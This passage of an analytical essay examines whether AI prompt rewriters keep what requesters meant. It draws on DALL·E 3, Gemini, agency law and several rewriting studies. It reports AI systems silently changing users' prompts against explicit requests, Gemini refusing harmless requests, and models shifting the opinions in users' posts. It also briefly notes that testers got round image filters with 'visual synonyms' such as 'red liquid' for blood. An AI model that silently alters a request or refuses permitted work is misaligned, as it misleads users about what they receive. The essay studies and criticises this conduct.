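These examples showed that the early model sometimes drew a public figure even after the rewrite had removed the name from the prompt, which OpenAI considered a problem. A requester could still get an image of Kim Jong-un, but only because the rewrite had failed to prevent it.

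OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and conflict with what a user prefers. It used "grounding" to mean adding details so that the model doesn't fall back on its defaults, and reported trouble with "over-grounding" in early versions. In one example, the rewrite added two human onlookers, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles, to a scene of tiny potato kings and their potato subjects.

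Adding even one word to a prompt could change the image more than the rewriter intended, and more than a reader could tell from comparing the two prompts. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man and the blurred scenery behind him. In a concert scene, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify the violinist's race. Calling the guitarist African had no such effect.

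### What the 64.0 measured

OpenAI tested six versions of the rewriting system, varying whether ChatGPT's instructions were tuned and whether a second language model rewrote the prompt again.

| Second rewrite | Untuned instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By a specially trained GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0. A second rewrite would have raised the score by 11 to 13 points, but OpenAI chose the simpler system after weighing speed, performance and the user's experience.

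It would be easy to read 77.1 as the percentage of users who got what they wanted, but the score combines accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's "idealized behavior". OpenAI's tests of demographic bias, for instance, checked whether the rewriter added gender and race to the prompts that *should* have them, and OpenAI decided which prompts those were. The figures are meaningful only in relation to one another. They show that a second rewrite brought prompts closer to the provider's ideal, but a requester who wanted the prompt left alone had no way to lower the score. (A later experiment did measure how DALL·E 3's rewriting affected people's results.)

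Until Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure in March 2026, developers there could read the revised prompt but could not disable or customize the rewriting. A developer who disliked a revision could write a more specific prompt, but the system would revise that one too. Microsoft also ran the revision before its content filter, so a rewrite could remove a name that might have led the filter to refuse the request, and the customer would get a different picture instead of an explanation.

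### What Google said about Gemini

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Some pictures had been historically wrong or offensive. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

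Outside commentators inferred that Gemini was adding words about ethnicity or gender to users' prompts before passing them to Imagen 2, the underlying image model. Raghavan did not say this, but the inference was reasonable because OpenAI had described such a step four months earlier. However, Raghavan's word "tuning" could also refer to changes in how Google trained a model, in which case it may not have altered any prompts. The episode is therefore good evidence that a provider's aim can override a clear request, but much weaker evidence of hidden rewriting.

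Raghavan set out a standard that also works for rewriters. If a user asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, the picture should reflect that. The system should vary the people it depicts only when the request leaves that open.

A historical request can determine the race and sex of the people shown without mentioning either. Suppose someone asks for a painting of the United States Senate in session in 1850. Every senator that year was a white man, so W(R) contains only pictures that show this. If a rewriter adds "including Black and Asian women", no picture can satisfy the new prompt, and W(R′) is empty. The image model will still draw something, but the picture must break either the historical condition or the added one. Adding the same words to "a portrait of a group of veterinarians" would only narrow the request.

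### Where the two purposes overlap

Let G be the set of outcomes that fit the provider's aims. I is still the set that the requester would accept, and I ∩ G contains the outcomes that belong to both. If that set has any members, a rewrite can serve both parties:

I ∩ G ≠ ∅

Someone who wants a picture of a friendly vet for a vaccination poster may accept a vet of any age, sex or descent. The provider can then choose these details for its own reasons and still give the requester a suitable picture. If I ∩ G is empty, no wording can satisfy both the requester and the provider. For example, a satirist who wants Kim Jong-un with a ukulele will not accept an unknown politician, so a provider that forbids pictures of Kim cannot give the satirist anything in I.

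The three views of faithful rewriting give different verdicts on OpenAI's examples.

| Rewrite | Same meaning | Requester's purpose | What is particular |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vet of stated age and descent | fails the addition check | succeeds if any vet will do | little to lose |
| Kim becomes a political leader | fails the omission check | fails for the satirist | loses the name |
| LeBron James becomes a basketball player | fails the omission check | may succeed if the joke is a very tall jockey | loses the name |
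| Humans join the potato subjects | fails the addition check | probably fails | loses a world made only of potatoes |

The potato rewrite is simply a mistake. Nothing in the original request conflicted with OpenAI's aims, so I ∩ G had many members, but the rewriter's output was not one of them. The Kim rewrite, by contrast, did what its provider wanted but failed the requester on all three views.

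The vet example is the hardest case because the provider's aim concerns many pictures at once. If a thousand people ask for a vet and all receive a picture of a young white woman, each may be satisfied, but the pictures together misrepresent the profession. This problem doesn't show up under any of the three views, because each compares a single request with its rewrite. Only the provider can see the whole collection, which gives it a good reason to choose among the outcomes in I, but no reason to choose one outside it.

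### What the law expects of agents

Agency law deals with people who act on someone else's behalf. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Courts often rely on the Restatement, though it is not legislation.

Under a section on interpreting instructions reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free law text, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct call for, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. An agent told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

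Much prompt expansion is incidental, like the gasoline. If an image model needs a description of the scene to draw it well, adding one is incidental to getting the picture. Replacing Kim Jong-un with "a political leader" can't be incidental, because it defeats the requester's objective.

The section also ranks the evidence for what an instruction means. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent goes by how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the words, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal. A rewriter that follows this order would use the average user's preferences only after looking for signs of what this user meant. The agent's view of the objective must also fit what the principal said, so the agent cannot attribute a nobler objective to the principal and act on it.

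The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority given and follow the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who won't continue can renounce that authority, but the renunciation takes effect only when the principal has notice of it. So the agent can stop openly, but has no corresponding right to carry out a different instruction and let the principal believe it was the original.

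Interpreters have a similar rule. Under the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators' *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012), members "do not soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed". An interpreter whose beliefs make impartiality difficult turns down the assignment or offers to withdraw. Interpreters must also disclose conflicts of interest, including those that affect their employers, and, if circumstances permit, ask for an explanation when something is unclear. Members whose employers also require them to give advice insist on a clear line between advising and interpreting. A rewriter that improves prompts and enforces company policy likewise does two jobs, and the requester usually can't tell which one produced a given change.

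Neither standard binds an image provider directly. Agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control, and a company that won't let customers switch off its rewriter has not accepted much control. The interpreters' code is also limited as a model because AUSIT does not hold interpreters responsible for what their clients say, whereas an image provider makes the picture itself. In that respect the provider is more like a painter working on commission, who may refuse to paint a living politician and may suggest another sitter. But if the painter delivered a portrait of somebody else without comment, the client would have good reason to complain.

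### The provider's best defense

A provider has duties to people other than the requester. The person in a picture never agreed to appear in it, and a convincing fake of a politician can mislead many people. Trademark and copyright law also limit what a provider can safely produce. The agency rules allow for part of this, since an agent has to follow only lawful instructions. These are strong reasons not to draw the picture, but none requires the provider to hide that it drew something else.

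The argument from bias is a better defense of a rewrite. If the rewrite hadn't described the vet, DALL·E 3's defaults would have determined the vet's appearance. OpenAI conceded that its own mix of people might not match the makeup of any particular culture. But some mix was unavoidable, and a deliberate one is easier to defend than one nobody chose. The provider can fairly claim that it took nothing from the requester, but only if the request left the choice open. The Senate of 1850 example shows how easily software could misjudge that.

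Providers also have a practical reason for secrecy, since a detailed explanation of every change would teach people what to try next. OpenAI's testers got around its filters with what it calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood, and could get pictures of known public figures by hinting at who they were. But hiding the change keeps little from a person trying to get a picture of Kim, who can see at once that the man on the beach is somebody else. It also misleads the honest user whose picture is only slightly wrong. A short notice such as "name removed" would tell both of them that a rule applied without explaining how the filter works.

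Finally, the provider can point to its terms of use, which may say that it modifies prompts. According to the American Law Institute, a principal's consent can excuse otherwise disloyal conduct if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the material facts that it knows would affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to know them. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A term such as "We may add visual detail to short prompts" could meet this test, but "We may modify your content" is too vague to cover replacing a named person. A user who writes "use my prompt exactly as written" has withheld consent for that request.

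### Refusing, telling and changing silently

One document shows all of these approaches. In *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*, the technology news site The Decoder published what appeared to be ChatGPT's hidden instructions for writing image prompts. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but The Decoder thought it was genuine because the model produced the same text for different accounts.

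If a user asked for a picture of a politician, the instructions told ChatGPT not to make it and to recommend other ideas. If a user asked for the style of a recent artist, ChatGPT was to say "I can't reference this artist" and then describe the style with three adjectives, a period and a medium. ChatGPT also had to "silently modify" descriptions that named or hinted at a specific person, even when the user had asked it to leave the prompt unchanged. The same instructions told it to maintain the original prompt's intent, but a rewriter cannot do both when that intent is to show a particular person.

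| | What the satirist receives | What the satirist knows | What the satirist can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | no picture | the provider won't draw this | go elsewhere or ask for something else |
| Disclosed change | a politician with a ukulele | the provider removed the name | accept the substitute or reject it |
| Silent change | a politician with a ukulele | the picture is wrong | reword the prompt, perhaps many times |

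The last two rows contain the same picture and differ only in what the satirist knows. A disclosed change is an offer the requester can turn down, so it can be the most useful response when the substitute might be acceptable, as in the example of LeBron James as a jockey. Refusal is better when a substitute would be pointless or the action is hard to undo. If an agent's provider forbids payments to a certain company, the agent should decline to make the payment and never pay a similar company instead.

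Refusals can also block harmless requests. When OpenAI ran 500 prompts that were likely to produce public figures through the launch version, ChatGPT or the image system refused 62.8% of them, 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without one. Many users may have been content with those pictures, since the prompts often did not explicitly ask for a public figure. A provider that refused all such prompts would have turned away people with harmless requests, as Gemini did. But users can recognize and report a mistaken refusal, whereas they would take a mistaken silent change for a failure of the image model unless it was as obvious as Gemini's.

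### What current systems disclose

Image providers now differ in how much of their prompt rewriting they show and how much they let people switch off. OpenAI's current image tool returns the revised prompt with the picture. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* covers Imagen, a family of image models that rewrites prompts by default. xAI's *Image Generation Tool*, updated in August 2026, describes how the chatbot Grok writes prompts for xAI's image model.

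| System | Can a developer read the rewrite? | Can a developer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image tool | yes | no off switch listed |
| Google's Imagen | only if the original is under 30 words | yes, with one setting |
| xAI's image tool | yes | yes, by sending an exact prompt straight to the image model |

Google Cloud also has a console where a person can read the enhanced prompt, edit it and decide whether to use it. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to offering the rewrite as a suggestion. In xAI's example, a request for a corgi surfing a big wave in the style of a Japanese woodblock print becomes "A corgi surfing a big wave, Japanese woodblock print style". That rewrite passes both equivalence checks, so there is hardly anything to disclose.

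OpenAI's rules on public figures have loosened as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that the company replaced its blanket restrictions with an opt-out for public figures when it introduced image generation in GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore has fewer reasons to remove a name from a prompt. It now gives "improved performance" as the reason for revising prompts, and its developer guide describes an explicit error for requests that break the rules. The error can indicate whether the request or the finished picture was blocked, and give a broad category such as harassment or violence. Policy may still influence some revisions, but developers can often tell a refusal from a bad picture.

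A revised prompt may also reveal less than it used to. The thinking mode in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before producing a picture, so some choices about the picture may come from steps other than the rewording.

Most of these disclosures go to developers. OpenAI advises them to keep the main message about a blocked request generic and to use the details for logs, support and light hints, such as a suggestion to remove abusive language. People who use a developer's app will probably learn that their request was blocked, but they will see a revised prompt only if the developer displays it.

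## Does a better result show that intent was kept?

On the purpose view, a rewrite succeeds if it makes an acceptable outcome more likely. Testing this directly requires knowing which outcomes the requester would accept, and usually nobody knows that. So most studies measure the quality of the result instead, and treat a better result as a sign that the rewriter understood the request.

Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict about how well rewriting works. In one, rewritten messages to a chatbot led to better answers about four times out of five. In the other, hidden rewriting erased more than half of what people gained from a better image model. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the exact rates may not hold for current products. But the two studies also define success differently, and that is still a problem with newer models.

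### Rewriting messages that had failed

Sarkar and colleagues took the disappointing exchanges they studied from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They rewrote each message and generated a new answer to it. A judge then read the conversation with both endings, in random order, and rated which was better on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-4o did the rewriting, the answering and the judging.

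| Conversation | Number | Rewrite won | Rewrite lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, seeking information | 2,397 | 80.1% | 19.0% |
| Software, creating something | 1,459 | 78.8% | 19.5% |
| Writing and journalism, creating something | 376 | 73.3% | 25.2% |
| Technology, seeking information | 349 | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Math and logic, seeking information | 346 | 79.5% | 18.0% |

Rewrites did somewhat better in conversations of five or more turns (83% wins against 78%), where the rewriter had more to go on.

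The comparison favors the rewrites in two ways. The logged answers are in the sample because a user disliked them, so a new answer from an equally good model would have an advantage even if the prompt stayed the same. The new answers also came from GPT-4o, while the logged ones came from whatever model the user had been using. The study did not have GPT-4o answer the original messages, so the win rate combines the effects of changing the prompt and changing the model.

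The chatbot that answers the rewritten request can have a large effect. Rewrites by the small model Ministral-3B won 42.6% of comparisons when it answered them itself and 66.8% when GPT-4o did. For Llama-3-8B, another small model, the same change raised the figure from 36.5% to 58.9%. This helps anyone who wants a cheap rewriter, but it also means that a win can come from the model that wrote the answer.

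### What the judge could see

The judge read each answer next to the prompt that produced it. Suppose a user asks how to fix a formula in Excel, and the rewriter adds that they have Excel 2016, as GPT-4o assumed in one of the rewrites that lost. An answer about Excel 2016 fits the rewritten message, so a judge who reads the two together may reward it. The judge was instructed to work out the user's goals from the conversation, but also to decide which ending offered "a richer user experience", and a more detailed request tends to get a richer answer.

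Five of the study's authors checked the judge, GPT-4o, by rating 100 conversations, with two raters for each. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme scores in 82% of cases and never gave a tie. The human raters gave an extreme score in 12% of cases and a tie in 23%. With ties removed, the human raters and GPT-4o agreed moderately well, at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

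Newer AI judges also call ties less often than people do. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had people and two models compare pairs of conversations. The models called ties in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs, while people called them in 22% of their ratings. A win rate from such a judge probably includes many pairs that a person would have found equally good.

A judge can also miss the one thing the user cared about. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, damaged good answers with small changes. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it deletes every user account instead of just the inactive ones. A model then tried to improve each damaged answer twice, once with feedback explaining the fault and once without. For the cases where only the version with feedback fixed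 the fault, the researchers asked a stronger model to judge which version was better.

| Source of the fault | Model that revised the answers | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate damage | large | 54.6% |
| Deliberate damage | small | 80.9% |
| Real user complaints | large | 34% |
| Real user complaints | small | 54% |

The figures for real complaints are less reliable, because a model also decided whether each answer had fixed the complaint, and human checks agreed with it only weakly (0.24, compared with 0.81 for the deliberate damage). When deliberate damage was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the undamaged one at least 96% of the time, but it did much worse when a model had also revised the rest of the text. Rewriting a prompt also changes the whole answer, so a judge may overlook a lost condition in the same way.

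### Counting lost intent

The five authors also rated intent directly. For the same 100 conversations, they learned which prompt was the rewrite and scored how far it preserved the user's intent, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (exactly). Their instructions were to ignore the answers, a sensible precaution because they had already judged those answers and an impression of quality easily affects other ratings. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, found that when outsiders rated conversations on several qualities, many of the ratings reflected a single overall impression.

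Based on the average of the two raters' scores, 74 rewrites kept the intent strongly (2.5 or 3), 21 kept it somewhat (2) and 5 scored below 2. An average of 2 can mean that both raters chose "somewhat", or that one thought the rewrite kept the intent exactly and the other thought the intent was lost altogether.

None of the raters was the requester, so they could compare the rewrite with the original message and the conversation, but not with anything the requester had left unsaid. Raters shown the Seattle prompt and its rewrite might reasonably have called the sunset faithful, and the requester, who was illustrating a wet November morning, could not have corrected them. The raters were also assessing their own project. Ratings from people outside it would be more convincing, though this doesn't show that the raters were biased.

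The sample is also small. With five failures in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is roughly 2% to 11%. If "somewhat" counts as a failure, there were 26 failures and the interval is about 18% to 35%. The definition of failure therefore affects the estimate more than sampling error does. Someone who holds the equivalence view would count "somewhat" as a failure, since a request that is only somewhat the same is a different request.

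For software questions, the rewrites that scored low were mostly attempts to make the request more specific or to spell out its goal, while most of those that kept the intent only tidied the structure or shortened the text. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), a study of rewriting with a small Microsoft model, similarly found that human raters generally accepted changes to wording and word order but strongly penalized changes in implied intent and unsupported additions.

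Most of the low scores, though, came from writing requests. Users had asked for something explicit or inappropriate, and the rewriter cleaned it up, often changing the intent completely. In one case, GPT-4o assumed that the user wanted the story to be "interesting or humorous, rather than inappropriate".

Rewrites that only change the style should therefore lose intent less often. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), a model restyled prompts to sound like different kinds of people, and a model judge rated 96.0% of the restyled WildChat prompts as making the same request. However, only 60.5% of them passed the check for the new style, and a rewriter that changes very little will keep the intent even when it fails to change the style.

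A rewrite can also read well and still get something important wrong. *VEILED-SH* (2026) used models to turn forum posts about self-harm into messages a person might send to a counselor or type into a search box. Two of its authors reviewed 270 rewrites that had already gone through automated quality checks. They rated the rewrites 4.41 out of 5 for naturalness, but estimated that 10.1% failed to preserve how severe the situation was. They agreed only weakly about which ones failed, so the 10.1% figure is uncertain.

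### How many rewrites did both

Sarkar and colleagues report how often rewrites led to better answers and how often they kept the intent, but not how often a single rewrite did both. Their figures do set limits. If a is the share of rewrites that won and b is the share that kept the intent, then

a + b − 1 ≤ share that did both ≤ the smaller of a and b

Across all five kinds of conversation, GPT-4o's rewrites won 79.6% of comparisons. If the 100 checked cases were typical, so that 74% of all rewrites strongly kept the intent, then between 54% and 74% of rewrites both won and strongly kept the intent.

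The published totals are consistent with very different shares of rewrites that both kept the intent and improved the answer. At the upper limit, every rewrite that kept the intent also improved the answer. At the lower limit, about a quarter of all rewrites produced a better answer to a request whose meaning had shifted at least a little. If "somewhat" keeping the intent is acceptable, the lower limit rises to about 75%.

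### Copying a picture

Researchers can also test whether a rewrite serves the requester by deciding in advance what the requester wants. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) did this in a December 2023 experiment with 1,893 people, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures, such as one of a woman in a face mask holding a shopping basket, and tried to reproduce it by writing prompts. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the best fifth.

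The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with its usual hidden rewriting by GPT-4, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone. Participants did not know which system they were using or that anything might reword their prompts.

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and compared each with the target. They used CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. For a generated picture with embedding g and a target with embedding t, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

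similarity = (g · t) / (|g| × |t|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The table shows how much each version of DALL-E 3 improved on DALL-E 2.

| System | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, told to leave prompts alone | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting | 0.0069 |

Rewriting therefore cost participants 0.0095 of the gain:

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 ≈ 58%

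The gain of 0.0164 is small in raw terms because similarity scores vary within a narrow range. It was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small but clear effect. The share lost was estimated at 58%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 76%. The gain with rewriting was barely distinguishable from zero (p = 0.042), and in a separate, planned test of participants' average performance, the researchers found no significant difference from DALL-E 2. The direction of the result is therefore safer to rely on than the 58% figure.

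GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts it had been told to leave alone, although usually by less, so the comparison group was not free of rewriting. If rewriting caused the loss, a comparison with unchanged prompts might have shown a larger one.

Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed what the participant meant. Participants in the two DALL-E 3 groups wrote prompts of similar length and revised them in similar ways, so the gap between the groups probably arose after they submitted their prompts.

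In another comparison, the researchers took prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3 with an instruction, mostly followed, to leave them unchanged. Similarity rose by 0.0084, slightly more than the 0.0069 gained when people used DALL-E 3 themselves but had their prompts rewritten. Rewriting apparently cancelled out whatever people gained from having ten attempts to learn how the better model responded.

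### Why the target matters, and how strict it is

The target picture shows the intended set, I. The researchers chose the picture and paid participants to match it, so nobody has to infer a participant's purpose from the words of the request. One participant asked for a stock photo of a woman with groceries and added, "Make sure she has on black gloves." A rewriter that put her in a bright supermarket aisle might well produce a better stock photo, but the score would go down unless the target also had that aisle.

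The score is only a substitute for a person's opinion. CLIP captures subject and style as well as appearance, so a picture can score well while getting a particular detail wrong. The researchers repeated the analysis with DreamSim, a measure designed to better match how people see similarity. Again, DALL-E 3 with the instruction to leave prompts alone did better than both other systems. The finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of CLIP, though both automatic measures could miss the same errors.

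Exact copying is also an unusually strict goal, because every detail the prompt leaves open has one right answer, which GPT-4 had to guess without seeing the picture. Most requests can be met in many ways. Someone who wants a watercolor for a holiday flat probably has no particular picture in mind, and a score based on one target would count many welcome additions as errors. The 58% is probably closer to a worst case than to the usual loss from rewriting. It matters most to people who already know how the finished picture should look, such as a designer adjusting a prompt to match it.

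### How both results can be right

| | Chatbot study | Picture study |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | messages that had led to a disappointing answer | every prompt a participant wrote |
| What the rewriter could see | the conversation so far | one prompt |
| What the requester wanted | unknown, and often open | one particular picture |
| What counted as success | a judge preferred the new answer | the picture resembled the target |

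A rewriter that adds plausible detail to every prompt could produce both results. The added detail would get a vague chatbot message a fuller answer, which a judge who values fullness will prefer, but it would also fill a picture with material that moves it away from the target. Jahani and colleagues measured only resemblance to the target, so it is quite possible that the rewritten prompts produced more attractive pictures.

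*Maestro* (2025), which describes a system that improves picture prompts over several rounds, gives a clear example of how a higher-scoring result can lose the user's intent. When a user enters a fantastical prompt, the language model may treat the scene as illogical and "fix" it. A judge who rewards plausibility would score the corrected scene higher, even though the user wanted the impossible one.

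The studies also differ in whether the model or the requester knew more about what was wanted. In the picture study, GPT-4 knew less about the target than the participant did, and the participant was correcting the prompt after every picture. Rewriting looks more promising when a request has failed and the model has context for repairing it than when the requester is already making corrections.

### Asking the people who wrote the prompts

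Unlike those two studies, *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked requesters which result they preferred. In it, 211 people continued conversations in their own words with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The model first sorted each prompt into one of 24 types of intent, such as factual queries or troubleshooting, and the participant confirmed or corrected the choice. The model then answered both the original prompt and a reformulated one, and the participant picked the better answer without knowing which prompt each answer came from.

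Unlike the WildChat comparison, this design controls for the model by having the same one answer both versions. The researchers counted only cases where the model had recognized the intent correctly and the two answers were within 10% of each other in length. This removed two common explanations for a preference: that the model had misunderstood the person or that one answer was longer.

| Model | Preferred the answer to the original prompt | Preferred the answer to the reformulated prompt |
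|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | 46.5% |

The difference was statistically significant for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. For GPT-4, the study shows that reformulating brought no overall benefit, but not that it made people less satisfied. Some types of request, including troubleshooting and idea generation, did better with reformulating, but the overall result is far from an 80% win rate.

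Part of the reason may be that recognizing a type of intent is much easier than knowing what someone wants. The template for factual queries asked for "a comprehensive response" with references if possible. Someone who asks when a bridge opened has made a factual query but hasn't asked for a comprehensive response. The model can categorize the request correctly and still add a condition that the requester never set.

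The participants are also imperfect judges of intent. They were continuing conversations that the researchers had supplied, so probably few of them needed the answers. The researchers also suspect that people find GPT-4's answers convincing with or without references. A requester's preference is good evidence that an answer suits them, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

### How much a good score should count

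A quality score can reveal some failures, but a good score is much less useful as a sign that nothing went wrong. Sarkar and colleagues examined the 19% of cases where GPT-4o's rewrites led to worse answers. In some of them, the rewriter had obeyed the message instead of rewording it. For example, when a message began with "modify:", it made the modification.

Suppose 95% of a system's rewrites keep the requester's intent, and 80% of those win against the original. These numbers are invented, but close to those in the WildChat study if "somewhat" counts as keeping the intent. What we can infer about intent from a win depends on how often the other 5% win.

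| Judge | Wins among rewrites that lost the intent | Chance that intent was kept, after a win | Chance that intent was kept, after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the conversation | 60% | 96% | 90% |
| Knows what the requester wanted | 10% | 99% | 81% |

Before any comparison, the chance that a rewrite had kept the intent was 95%. A win from the judge who sees only the conversation raises that chance by one point, because that judge also likes most of the rewrites that changed the request. About 4% of that judge's winners had lost the intent, compared with under 1% of the informed judge's winners. Even with the informed judge, most losing rewrites had kept the intent and lost for some other reason.

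Adding more outside judges won't necessarily help. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, two human raters agreed more with an outside model judge than with the simulated user. But the simulated user, which had the full description of what it needed, was better at telling successful results from failed ones. The human raters and the model judge agreed partly because they lacked the same information.

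A developer without access to the requester can still make the comparison fairer by giving the original prompt and the rewrite to the same model. *Boogu-Image-0.1* says that a rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt unchanged, which is a suitable minimum for this test. How much passing shows about intent depends on what the score measures. The same report warns that a detailed, attractive picture can still leave the user dissatisfied. If the score measures only beauty, a rewriter could meet the minimum every time and still give the satirist a picture of the wrong politician.

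## Do rewrites drift toward the model's own habits?

Comparing two results shows which one a judge prefers, but not whether a rewriter makes the same small change to nearly every text. If the third view is right, we should expect this, because the model will pull unusual texts toward the way it normally writes, much as Berman thought fluent translators do. The best evidence on this comes from social media posts and student essays, not from requests.

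Some of these findings apply to rewritten requests. The experiments used the same kind of models that rewrite requests and often told them to keep the writer's meaning, so they show how well models follow that instruction. The directions and sizes of the changes apply less well, because a post usually takes a side and a request like "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" doesn't. People also want a post to read well, so it invites more polishing than a search query does.

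The closest match is a request on a disputed subject. Suppose a debater asks a research agent for the case against gun control, and the rewriter changes this to a request for a balanced overview. The resulting report is sound, but the debater can't use half of it.

### Same side, different strength

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested nine models from five families on 13 disputed topics. The models turned a person's argument into a post in one task and improved a post someone had already written in the other. Both tasks included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

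To measure opinion, the researchers gave each text a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Five classifiers, each built on a different embedding model, compared the text with the average human text on either side of the topic. The final score was an average that gave more weight to the more accurate classifiers. If a text scored x before rewriting and y afterward, the bias was y − x.

The main analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the same side of 0.5 as the original, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their views. A quick reader would therefore see the same opinion in both versions. The paper opens with an imagined example, in which "AI might be a useful tool" for education becomes a call to embrace AI and revolutionize education for every student. Both versions favor AI in education, but the rewrite drops the writer's caution.

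In the post-improvement task, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts against atheism and in favor of every other topic. Most of the other models behaved similarly. In the task that started from arguments, the models shifted texts toward gun control. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, a summary of the study, adds that models shifted texts toward marijuana legalization and feminism and against the death penalty.

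Political preference can't be the whole explanation for these results. When asked to improve posts, Gemma made those about Hillary Clinton more favorable, and it did the same for those about Donald Trump. A general habit of positive wording would explain that better than a preference for either candidate.

The researchers also asked the models for a statement on each topic. Models that expressed a more favorable opinion of a topic tended to shift posts further in its favor, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.41), so stated opinions accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in bias. The models spoke favorably of atheism, for example, but still edited posts against it. A developer therefore can't find out how a model will change requests by asking for its views.

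One weakness of the scoring is that polishing alone could move a text toward one side's average if people on that side write more polished posts. The researchers checked their method by telling the models to adopt various ideologies, and the scores moved as expected. On abortion, for example, the usual shift in favor weakened and even reversed as the assigned viewpoint became more conservative. This shows that opinion affects the scores, but it doesn't rule out that style does too. Human readers would be a better test, as the researchers acknowledge.

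### When the habit comes from an instruction

A model's habits can also come from the company that deploys it. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to add context to other people's posts. They gave Grok 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and collected 1,170 claims from its explanations. They then used another model to classify each claim by the side it supported.

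When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, more than half of the claims agreed with it and only 4% opposed it.

X publishes the feature's instructions, so the researchers could remove the four guidelines in them one at a time. The imbalance depended on the guideline that included the words "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, they found no statistically significant bias in either direction.

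The audit covered one topic and posts from 2016, and the feature explains posts without rewriting them. But the audit shows how a general phrase can have a one-sided effect that isn't apparent from its wording. A provider that tells its rewriter to make requests "clear and engaging" could unintentionally cause a similar shift, and would have to test the instruction to find out.

### Essays, and edits that should only fix grammar

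For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and the rest let it write much of the essay.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI, according to a model that classified the essays. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

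The model may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers randomly assigned access, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write for them. Also, many heavy users were asking for new text rather than a rewrite of their own.

Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. This supports the worry behind the invented example of the Aberdeen speech, which pleased the daughter even without the word "thrawn".

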